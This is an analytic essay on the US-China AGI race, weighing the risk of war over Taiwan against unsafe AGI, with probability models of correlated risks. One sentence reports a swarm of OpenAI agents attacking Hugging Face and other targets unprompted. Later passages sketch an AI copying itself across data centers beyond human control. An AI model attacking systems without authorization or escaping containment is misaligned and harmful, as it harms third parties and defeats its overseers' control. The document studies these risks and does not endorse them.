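# Correlated risks in racing to AGI: war over Taiwan and unsafe AI

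## Why the two dangers are usually weighed against each other

Commentators on the AI rivalry between the United States and China worry about two disasters. One is a war over Taiwan, the self-governed island of about 23 million people that Beijing claims and that makes most of the world's best AI chips. The other is a disaster with AI itself. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass humans at nearly all such work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that people could direct and correct such systems. AGI is unsafe if it is put into use without adequate assurance that people can do this. The worst result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain the system.

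A government can race, developing AGI as fast as possible to get there before its rival, or it can choose restraint, deliberately slowing or limiting the work, alone or by agreement. Much of the debate over that choice treats the two dangers as a trade-off, in which a country reduces one by accepting more of the other.

### Taiwan's place in the chip supply

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5% of all pure foundries' revenue, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. Taiwan's share of advanced chips is higher, though estimates vary with what is counted. *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) put it at about 90%. At Davos in January, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,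 put Taiwan's share of "high-end" chips at 97%. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) cited a lower TrendForce estimate, which gave TSMC 69% of the world's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. That estimate measures factory capacity, and Intel uses most of its plants for its own processors. The higher figures are closer to the true share for chips that train large AI models.

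After an AI processor is made, it has to be joined in one package with stacks of very fast memory. TSMC's method for doing this, known as CoWoS, has been a bottleneck for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware, in *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, reported that CoWoS capacity rose from about 35,000 wafers a month in late 2024 to about 80,000 a year later. TSMC aims for 130,000 by the end of 2026, using new facilities also in Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reportedly reserved more than 60% of the total for 2025 and 2026. Taiwan also supplied about 90% of the servers that hold AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers*.

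Moving all this elsewhere takes years. TSMC began making Nvidia-grade chips in Arizona in 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, pointed out that those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. They thought any real American independence unlikely before 2030. President Trump has said he expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029. Taiwan's economics ministry, in projections reproduced by Tung, expects the island to keep about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80% in 2036. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing how indispensable the island is. But the American commitments are public and the construction times are long, and it is hard to see how the United States could reach Trump's figure by 2029.

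### What a war could consist of

China has options well short of invasion. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a "quarantine" in which law-enforcement bodies, such as the coast guard, take control of sea or air traffic around the island. Beijing would set the terms on which ships and aircraft come and go, without sealing Taiwan off. The researchers judged in 2024 that a quarantine was more likely in the near term than an invasion.

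In a blockade, the military takes charge and drastically cuts traffic. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by Lin, Hart and colleagues, describes its purpose as breaking the will of Taiwan's people to resist. The blockade the Pentagon describes, as the Taipei Times (2025) summarized it, would last weeks or months and include missile strikes and perhaps the seizure of Taiwan's outlying islands, to force Taipei to negotiate or surrender. Taiwan imports almost 98% of its energy and can stockpile little of it, so it would struggle to endure a long blockade. A blockade of this kind could grow into a wider war, and so could a quarantine, which need not involve any shooting.

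Beyond these, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (US Department of War, 2025) lists a campaign of missile and air strikes and an amphibious invasion as the most dangerous options. The department wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This is a target for readiness, though readers often mistake it for a planned date for war. According to the same assessment, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported it, China's leaders remain unsure that their forces could take the island while also holding off the United States.

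US policy deliberately leaves open whether American forces would fight. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2025), in *Lights Out?*, ran 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade with different degrees of involvement on each side. In the mildest scenarios, China used only nonmilitary forces and Taiwan held back. At the highest level of American escalation, which CSIS (2025) labeled "wider war", US forces attack targets on the Chinese mainland. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Even leaving those aside, a major conflict would cost about $10 trillion, or 10.2% of world output, and a blockade about 5%, by Bloomberg Economics' estimates.

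### How close the race is

The United States leads China in the quality of AI models by months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of the Claude models, estimated in May that American systems led by at least several months. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported in August that, by one institute's measure, the best American model beat its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%, down from a double-digit gap. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap further. The release rattled Washington and Wall Street, Sherry Hsiao wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

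America's lead over China is much larger in compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Anthropic cited an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. American companies also plan to spend far more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

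So the larger and more durable part of the American lead comes from chips made in Taiwan. Because US export controls cut China off from the best of these chips, it has less to lose than it once did if the supply ends.

It is also unclear how far China is running the same race. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a commission of the US Congress, warned against assuming that Beijing shares the American fixation on having the best model. Chinese companies have meanwhile taken the lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it debatable whether Xi Jinping believes AGI is near, and saw China putting its effort into robotics and other applications. But a few months' lead matters more when progress is fast, and it has become very fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically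 faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

### The case for racing

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance was already shaping US policy under President Biden. From October 2022, the government both supported American developers and imposed controls meant to slow Chinese ones. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes this combination to fears that an authoritarian state would reach AGI first.

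The best-known arguments for racing to AGI come from two 2024 documents. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted a healthy lead partly for safety, since a country with a rival close behind has no time to stop and fix problems. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its leading recommendation. It did so in the same annual report that called Taiwan "by far the most dominant" producer of advanced chips and warned that any disruption there would hurt American security (Taipei Times, 2024).

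The idea has support in both parties. At a House hearing, Democrats and Republicans insisted that the United States must lead (Fox Business, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*). In a May 2026 interview, Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

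Framed as a trade-off, the case for racing to AGI is roughly that if China gets there first, it may gain a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat its rivals and cancel their nuclear deterrent, and may keep it for good. On this view, a war over Taiwan would be terrible, but it is uncertain and American strength may deter it, so some added risk of war is worth accepting. Advocates seldom state that conclusion, but it follows from wanting to win a contest that they themselves describe as one for military supremacy.

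Amodei's position is more complicated because he wants to slow down. He was responding to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with China. But according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he would let democracies slow only by the amount of their lead, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei kept this limit and rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

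Both sides of the argument criticized Anthropic's AI slowdown plan. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that it would help Beijing. But the plan also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) described the hostile reply from China's commerce ministry.

### The case for not provoking a war

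People who fear the war more start from how an American lead looks to China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faulted Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race that neither wanted. Bauschard wrote that China might see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window".

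Bauschard also doubted that winning the race is worth as much as its advocates suppose. A country can lead in model benchmarks and trail in robotics, factories or energy. Fielding drones, for example, also takes minerals, factories and trained units. If a lead of a few months brings no decisive advantage, it is not worth risking a war between nuclear powers, and the United States would do better to accept a slower race, or even to lose it. Bauschard did not go that far and thought the United States should keep pace with China. Few American writers accept losing outright, so this version of the trade-off appears more often as a worry about racing than as a policy proposal.

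### The assumption both cases share

Advocates of racing and opponents of provocation disagree about which disaster is worse. But both assume, mostly without saying so, that racing leads to a better outcome with AI and a higher risk of war, and that restraint does the reverse.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that under restraint the chance of a war over Taiwan is 5% and the chance of an AI disaster, whether Chinese domination or loss of control, is 20%. Suppose racing changes these to 8% and 12%. Racing then adds three percentage points of war risk and removes eight points of AI risk. Leaving aside the case in which both disasters happen, the choice depends on how bad each disaster is relative to the other. Racing is the better policy for anyone who thinks the AI disaster is more than three-eighths as bad as the war, and restraint is better for anyone who thinks it is less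 bad than that.

Racing could also lower the risk of war while raising the risk of unsafe AGI. Anthropic's paper described an "overwhelming AI advantage" as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", and a critic could object that pursuing this advantage leads to haste and unsafe AGI. Anthropic argues instead that a neck-and-neck race makes developers careless, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies room for safety as well as deterring China. If so, winning the race would reduce both dangers. But those benefits depend on already having a large, secure lead, and the American lead in models is a matter of months. While the United States tries to extend it, Beijing would have the most reason to feel threatened and developers would have the least time to spare.

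The first challenge to the trade-off is that racing may raise both risks before anyone has won. It could give China a motive to strike before the American lead becomes secure, and it could leave developers in both countries less time to test what they build. If racing raised the AI risk in the invented example from 20% to 22%, the exchange rate would disappear, because racing would be worse on both counts however a person weighs a war against an AI disaster.

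The other challenge is that a war over Taiwan might itself lead to unsafe AGI, so the world could suffer both disasters. Fighting could stop the factories that supply AI chips, but the data centers already built would still be running. Governments at war could turn them to military use, with less patience for safety than they had in peacetime.

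## What it means for the two risks to be correlated

People who call the two risks "correlated" may mean that racing to AGI makes both disasters more likely, that the disasters tend to happen in the same circumstances although neither causes the other, or that a war over Taiwan would cause unsafe AGI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a government would act differently depending on which one it believed.

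Let W stand for a war over Taiwan and U for unsafe AGI, each happening at some point in the same period, say ten years. They can happen in either order. A quarantine without fighting does not count as W. Domination by a China that keeps control of its own AI does not count as U, so racing could make W and U more likely and still reduce the risk of Chinese domination, which supporters of racing fear most.

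### Three claims behind one word

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a single policy, racing to AGI, makes both war and unsafe AI more likely. They argue that a race would push countries to skimp on safety, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and leave each side less sure of the other's strength. A collision between two ships off Taiwan, which officials might once have had days to defuse, could then turn into a war.

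Racing to AGI could raise the risks of both war over Taiwan and unsafe AI, even if neither affects the other. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart attacks, whether or not either disease causes the other. Similarly, racing might lead to war in some futures and to unsafe AGI in quite different ones.

To support the claim, a researcher has to compare each risk under racing with the same risk under restraint, using separate evidence for each risk. Evidence that AI companies cut their testing short whenever a competitor catches up would bear on unsafe AGI and hardly at all on war. The most useful evidence about war would come from Beijing and show whether leaders and military planners treat American progress toward AGI as a reason to act sooner. Since nobody can observe the same period under both policies, much of the comparison will depend on judgment.

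Even once Washington has decided to race, the two disasters might tend to occur together because of a common cause, a third factor that makes both more likely. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing are the obvious candidate. If Beijing stopped answering the military hotlines, incidents near Taiwan would be more likely to escalate, and officials in both capitals might be more willing to deploy AI systems before testing was finished. The original cause could be quite remote. The reference entry *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which could raise international tension and so set off an AI race.

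It would be evidence of a common cause if both dangers rose and fell with the same factor while the policy stayed the same. Neither disaster has happened, so researchers would have to use proxies, such as dangerous encounters in the Taiwan Strait and releases of AI models with incomplete testing. Suppose that both were more frequent when relations were bad, but that among equally bad months, those with more encounters did not have more of these releases. Bad relations would then explain the pattern well, and there would be no need to suppose that the encounters cause the releases.

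A stronger claim is that one risk directly causes the other. A government that was losing ships in the Taiwan Strait might take over its country's data centers, waive the safety tests on a new AGI, and use it for cyberattacks. Causation could also run the other way, if an inadequately tested AGI mistook a Chinese exercise for an attack and American forces responded. To test for direct causation, a researcher would look for decisions that governments made because of the fighting, and would compare wars with equally tense crises that stopped short of war. If governments waive the tests in both, the tension is responsible rather than the fighting.

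A preventive attack is harder to classify because racing could raise both risks while the disasters themselves were negatively correlated. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if ASI promised a decisive military advantage, a rival would have reason to attack the data centers and chip plants behind it before the work was finished. Racing would then have made war more likely, because the prospect of ASI would cause the war before anyone had deployed it. But if the attack succeeded, the war would make unsafe AGI less likely, so each disaster would tend to happen in futures without the other.

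Evidence about negatively correlated risks can be confusing because it can point to both risks at once. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018) models people who find evidence of two perils, although they know that they face at most one. The perils are a hostile AI and the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops civilizations from spreading through space. Similarly, photographs of a vast new data center might make an analyst more afraid of both an attack on it and an accident inside it, even though the attack would prevent the accident.

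### The chance of both and the chance of either

The joint probability, the chance that both disasters happen, is

P(both) = P(W) × P(U | W)

where P(U | W) is a conditional probability, the chance of unsafe AGI given that there is a war. If the two are independent, a war makes no difference to the chance of unsafe AGI, and the formula becomes P(W) × P(U). The chance of at least one disaster is

P(at least one) = P(W) + P(U) − P(both)

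The subtraction is there because adding the two risks counts the futures with both disasters twice.

Someone who knows the separate risks, but has no idea how they are related, can still put limits on the joint probability:

max(0, P(W) + P(U) − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(P(W), P(U))

These limits are called Fréchet bounds. The upper limit on the probability of both disasters is the probability of the less likely one. The lower limit is zero unless the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, in which case there must be some chance that both happen.

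Suppose, for illustration, that each risk is 20%. Then out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 contain a war over Taiwan and 20 contain unsafe AGI.

| Relation between W and U | Both | Exactly one | At least one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Independent | 4% | 32% | 36% | 64% |
| Full overlap | 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If each risk stays at 20%, more correlation makes the world *less* likely to suffer any disaster at all, as the "at least one" column shows. Every row has 40 disasters spread across 100 futures, so when more of them fall in the same futures, more futures have none.

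*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) proves a general version of this for two people who may each die. In its example, one person has a 50% chance of dying and the other has a 25% chance. If the deaths overlap as little as possible, the two never die together, but the chance that both survive is only 25%. If the deaths overlap as much as possible, the chance that both die rises to 25%, and the chance that both survive rises to 50%.

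They also give the formula that connects the joint probability to the correlation coefficient, ρ, the usual statistical measure of how closely two things vary together:

P(both) = P(W) × P(U) + ρ × √[P(W)(1 − P(W))] × √[P(U)(1 − P(U))]

If each risk has a 20% probability, the probability that both occur is 4% plus 16% times ρ, the correlation coefficient. A seemingly weak coefficient of 0.25 doubles this joint probability from 4% to 8%. The coefficient cannot fall below −0.25, because the joint probability would then be negative.

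None of this makes racing safer. The table holds each risk at 20%, but the argument against racing is that it raises both. Suppose each risk is 10% under restraint and 20% under racing, and the disasters are independent under either policy. Under restraint, there is a 1% chance of both disasters and a 19% chance of at least one. Under racing, those chances rise to 4% and 36%. Doubling each risk quadruples the chance of both disasters and nearly doubles the chance of at least one, even without any correlation.

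Racing would still do damage even if the two disasters ruled each other out, as they might if the war were a successful preventive attack. Racing would then reduce the chance of both from 1% to zero, but raise the chance of at least one from 19% to 40%.

An outsider who does not know which policy Washington will choose would still see a correlation, because the policy is a common cause of both risks. If racing and restraint are equally likely in this example, each disaster has a 15% chance overall. The chance of both is 2.5%, the average of 1% and 4%, compared with 2.25% if the disasters were independent. The government making the choice needs the separate figures for each policy rather than the average.

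### What an uncertain common cause does

The effect grows when the common cause matters more. Suppose that the world will turn out to be either tense or calm, with equal chances, and that nobody knows which. In the tense world each disaster has a 35% chance, and in the calm world each has a 5% chance. Within either world the disasters are independent. Averaged over the two worlds, each risk is 20%, as before, but the joint probability is

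½ × (35% × 35%) + ½ × (5% × 5%) = 6.25%

The 6.25% chance of both disasters is more than one and a half times the 4% found by multiplying the two averages. The chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, from 36% to 33.75%.

In this example, the outbreak of war is evidence that unsafe AGI is more likely, even though the war does not cause the added risk. Seven out of eight wars happen in the tense world, so anyone who learns that a war has begun should conclude that the world is probably the tense one and raise their estimate of the chance of unsafe AGI from 20% to about 31%.

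A common cause has to make a large difference to both risks before it has much effect on the joint probability. If each risk were 25% in the tense world and 15% in the calm one, the joint probability would be 4.25%, compared with 4% under independence. Someone who relies on a common cause therefore has to show that it changes both risks by a large amount, which is much harder than naming a factor that plausibly affects both.

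Direct causation could produce the same figures as the tense and calm worlds. If unsafe AGI had a 31.25% chance after a war and about a 17% chance without one, the separate risks would again be 20% each and the joint probability 6.25%. The two explanations differ only in what happens when somebody intervenes. Suppose Taiwan buys enough missiles to rule out a war, but relations between Washington and Beijing stay as bad as they were. If war causes unsafe AGI, the chance of unsafe AGI falls from 20% to about 17%. If bad relations cause both, it stays at 20%, whereas ensuring a calm world would cut each risk to 5% and the chance of both to 0.25%. Forecasts of how often the two disasters coincide are therefore not enough to determine which remedy would work.

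The table held the separate risks fixed, but direct causation tends to raise them too. Suppose again that the two risks are independent and 20% each. If a war instead raised the chance of unsafe AGI to 50%, the overall chance of unsafe AGI would rise from 20% to 26%, and the chance of both disasters would rise from 4% to 10%. The chance of at least one would still be 36%, because all the additional AI failures would happen in futures that already contained a war.

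### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which could destroy humanity or its long-term potential, from risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely even if they could not cause one by themselves. War between great powers matters largely as a risk factor, whereas an asteroid is an existential risk.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord measured a factor's contribution to existential risk by how far the total risk would fall if that factor were removed. He guessed that guaranteeing no great-power war this century would reduce the total by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so great-power war accounts for about one chance in 60, far more than asteroids do.

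A war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would be a great-power war, and so both a disaster in itself and a possible factor in AI risk. Ord's estimate of a tenth is a guess that covers existential risks of every kind, and it includes the harm countries do just by expecting a war, when they build more weapons and cooperate less. It therefore does not measure how much a war over Taiwan would raise the chance of unsafe AGI. *A critique of The Precipice*, a seven-week review of one chapter of the book by four reviewers, praises its mathematics of combined risks but doubts its probabilities. The reviewers knew of no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

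Risk factors can overlap, so the shares of risk that people assign to them may add up to more than the total. In the example where war raises the chance of unsafe AGI to 50%, six of the 26 percentage points depend on war. Diplomats could remove those six points by keeping the peace, and AI companies could remove the same six by refusing to skip safety tests in wartime. Each group could fairly claim credit for all six, but adding their claims together would count the same reduction twice.

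The reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* report that Ord thinks we should expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. He recommends first assuming the risks are independent, then checking how the answer changes if they are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. In the 20% example, eliminating war cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 36% to 20% if the two risks are independent, and from 40% to 20% if they never overlap. If they overlap completely because of a common cause, eliminating war alone leaves the chance at 20%, since unsafe AGI still arrives in the same 20 futures.

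Discussing climate change and pandemics, Ord told 80,000 Hours that he is wary of arguments about "double catastrophes". If two independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, both will happen only one time in 10,000, so the combination matters little compared with the single risks unless something links them. This objection applies fully if a war over Taiwan and unsafe AGI are each about 1% likely. It is much weaker if each is 20% likely, because even independent disasters would then coincide one time in 25.

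### Risk-risk tradeoffs

An older literature, mostly about health and the environment, covers policies that reduce one danger and increase another. In their 1995 collection of case studies, *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the danger it creates or worsens the "countervailing risk". *Risk risk tradeoffs* (2017) retells one of their examples. The United States stopped logging in large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, and ended up importing cellulose from less sustainable sources, such as Siberia and eucalyptus plantations in Brazil.

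For supporters of racing, the target risk is that China reaches AGI first, and a war over Taiwan is a countervailing risk. Graham and Wiener also sort tradeoffs by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. They call it risk transformation when both differ. Racing is partly a risk transformation, because it would give Americans protection from Chinese AI while increasing the danger to the people of Taiwan, who cannot vote in US elections.

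If racing makes unsafe AGI more likely as well as war over Taiwan, the tradeoff is between those two risks combined and the risk of Chinese domination. Someone who feared Chinese domination enough could accept that racing raises both risks and still want to race.

### When the harms add and when they interact

How much it matters that two disasters coincide depends on what the combination would be like. Let H(W) be the harm from a war alone and H(U) the harm from unsafe AGI alone. Let I be the difference between the harm when both happen and the sum of the two. The expected harm, the average over all the possible futures, is then

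P(W) × H(W) + P(U) × H(U) + P(both) × I

If the harms add, I is zero and correlation does not change the average harm. A war that wrecked Asian trade and an AI accident that crippled hospitals in Europe might come close to this. If the harms are capped, so that a second disaster adds little damage, I is negative and it is better for the disasters to coincide. If each disaster makes the other worse, I is positive and it is better for them to happen separately.

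The next table gives the expected harm if each disaster has a 20% chance of happening and does 100 units of harm on its own. The units are invented.

| Relation between W and U | Harms add (both = 200) | Harms are capped (both = 100) | Harms compound (both = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Independent | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| Full overlap | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths studied the capped case in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025). If any one of several catastrophes would end humanity, it matters much less whether the others happen too, so the sensible aim is to maximize the chance of surviving all of them. For independent risks, that chance is the product of the separate chances of survival, which can make the best priorities counterintuitive. Suppose people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving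 another. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

The researchers asked volunteers to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. The volunteers spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the catastrophes they were least likely to survive. The effect is milder when the risks are as low as 20%. Halving one of two independent 20% risks lowers the chance of at least one disaster by eight percentage points, not the ten that simple addition would suggest.

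Two disasters can also do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. *Combination existential risks* (Brennan, 2019) points out that animal extinctions often have several causes, and describes cases in which one event makes another deadly when it otherwise would not be. A war over Taiwan could make an AI accident deadly in this way. To contain an AI system that had copied itself into data centers in several countries, American and Chinese engineers might have to share what they knew and shut down machines at the same moment. Their governments would be unlikely to allow that during a war.

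Some people would also give extra weight to two disasters happening at once, even if neither made the other worse, because they dread very large losses. Bernard and colleagues call this catastrophe aversion and note that it is not obvious that a society should have it.

How the harms combine depends on which event comes first and on how bad unsafe AGI turns out to be, which could be anything from a narrow escape to human extinction. If loss of control came first and killed everyone, a war over Taiwan would add nothing, and the cap would apply. If the war came first, it could kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive to be harmed by the AI. This is also the order in which the war could cause the unsafe AGI. In the example where war raises the chance of unsafe AGI to 50%, the causal link adds nothing to the expected harm if the harms are capped at 100, six units if they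 add up, and 12 if they compound. The last two figures are more realistic for a war that most people would survive.

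## How racing could make war over Taiwan more likely

No country has yet gone to war over AGI, so the evidence that racing would make a war over Taiwan more likely is indirect. It comes from theories about why states fight, a few attempts to apply those theories to AI, some wargames, and earlier arms races. China might attack to stop the United States from reaching AGI first, or might decide that it could now manage without the island's chip plants. American leaders might come to feel that those plants were essential. Either government might also misread the other in a fast-moving crisis.

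### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that states often fail to reach one partly because of the commitment problem, an idea that Robert Powell developed further in 2006. A state that is gaining power can offer its rival generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to honor them once it is strong enough to break them. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

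Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are fighting over something worth 100 units this year and 300 units over all later years. A war today would settle the dispute for good, and each side would lose 20 units by fighting. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 50% of 400, minus 20, or 180 units to it.

By next year, the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 10%. To keep the peace, the rising state could hand over all 100 units this year. But next year it would only have to concede what the declining state could expect to get by fighting then, which is 10% of 300, minus 20, or 10 units. The declining state therefore can't believe any peaceful offer worth more than 110 units, so it attacks, even though both sides know all the figures and each would get 200 units from an even split that lasted.

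If the chance of winning fell only to 40%, the best believable offer would be worth 200 units, and the declining state would have no reason to attack. It would also have no reason to attack if it lost 150 units in the war, because fighting now would then be worth only 50. A preventive attack makes sense only if the shift in power is large and the losses from war are small enough.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why AGI could make the commitment problem unusually hard to solve. An American president's promise never to use AGI to threaten China's survival would reassure Beijing only if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains from a decisive military advantage might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. Intentions can also change, so Chinese leaders would have to trust future presidents, who would hold more power than anyone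 has held before.

Patell and Guest also stress that Chinese leaders would see a reason to attack only if they believed all of three things, namely that AGI can bring a decisive military advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy their state. If they doubted any of these, a fairly modest reassurance might be enough to dissuade them. They might also expect to catch up later, in which case the reassurance would only have to hold until then.

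### How likely a preventive attack is

Researchers disagree widely about the danger. Burdette and Demelash, who wrote the main study of the question, are at the skeptical end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works through three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The think tank RAND published a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which reached the same conclusion.

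The RAND study names four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well each kind of preventive action would work, what a country would lose by taking it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger but stays at peace. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages quickly and permanently. It is much smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that has fallen behind has time to catch up.

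Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, concluded from this in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that persuading presidents and generals that AGI will transform the world may also give them a reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The United States is more likely to gain such a monopoly first, which suggests that a preventive attack would more probably be an American one on Chinese AI projects. China might respond by firing on American bases in the Pacific or by moving against Taiwan, but this path to war involves more steps than the usual scenario, in which Beijing strikes because it is losing the race.

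Racing could be dangerous even if a preventive war remained unlikely. If racing raised the chance of such a war from 1% to 3%, for example, it would triple the risk. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of racing's effect on that risk.

Rendall and colleagues have their own reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency would leave them unprepared for a loss of control, but it would also keep them from starting a war. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless think that governments might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Governments would be least likely to stay complacent, and most tempted to attack preventively, if the rival's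 AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

Fearon, whose work helped explain the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would create one between nuclear powers. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI would not neutralize a nuclear deterrent. To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, using thousands of components that nobody could test together beforehand. Even a perfect missile defense would not be enough, because a desperate government could smuggle bombs into American ports. Nuclear weapons make even North Korea, with its tiny economy, very hard to invade. If an American AGI could not threaten China's survival, China would not need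 to start a war to stop the United States from building it.

This objection is strong against the most dramatic version of preventive war but weaker for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AGI could make ordinary forces much better at taking or holding territory that is not vital to a nuclear power. He guesses that it would mostly help the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground or water while better sensors track them. China's leaders could feel sure that no American AGI would ever topple them and still fear that it would soon make Taiwan impossible to invade. They would then face a smaller commitment problem, in which they could either fight for the island now or give up the option of taking it by force.

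How much that matters depends on how far they were already relying on force and on what they believe about AGI, whether or not the belief is true. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. An attack on an AI project would be just as destructive if the project turned out to be harmless.

Mueller also gives two reasons why China might not want to stop an American AGI project at all. First, China could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and then use them more effectively in its factories and armed forces. If that were its plan, bombing the American project would only hurt China. Second, because private companies are building American AI, Beijing might doubt that Washington could control an AGI or use it as a weapon. Patell and Guest cite research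 that offers some evidence against this second reason. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human Go players, Chinese military analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

### Attacking data centers without a war over Taiwan

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AGI project would not have to fight over Taiwan. Mueller lists data centers, power supplies, laboratories, AI models and individual researchers as possible targets, and the methods range from missile strikes to hacking, sabotage and assassination. Many of these methods would be hard to trace, so the victim would have trouble retaliating. Some strategists hope that the threat of such sabotage would prevent a race altogether. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents this argument as depending on the United States being willing to back down rather than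 risk a world war.

The best target also depends on how soon Chinese leaders expect an American company to have AGI. If they expected it in three months, destroying TSMC's plants would do little to stop it, because the company would already have its chips. Sabotaging its data centers would work better. If they expected it in five years, cutting off Taiwan's chips could matter a great deal, but they would be much less sure that the threat was real, and they would have time to try something less dangerous. A war over Taiwan is an attractive way to stop an American AGI only in a period between these two, when leaders are fairly confident that it is coming and its developers still need many more chips.

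An open missile attack on data centers in Virginia or Texas would be a direct attack on the United States, and fighting could then spread to Taiwan. But a cyberattack that ruined a few months of training might lead to nothing worse than sanctions and a cyberattack in return. So the chance that an attack on AI development causes a war over Taiwan is lower than the chance of the attack itself, perhaps much lower.

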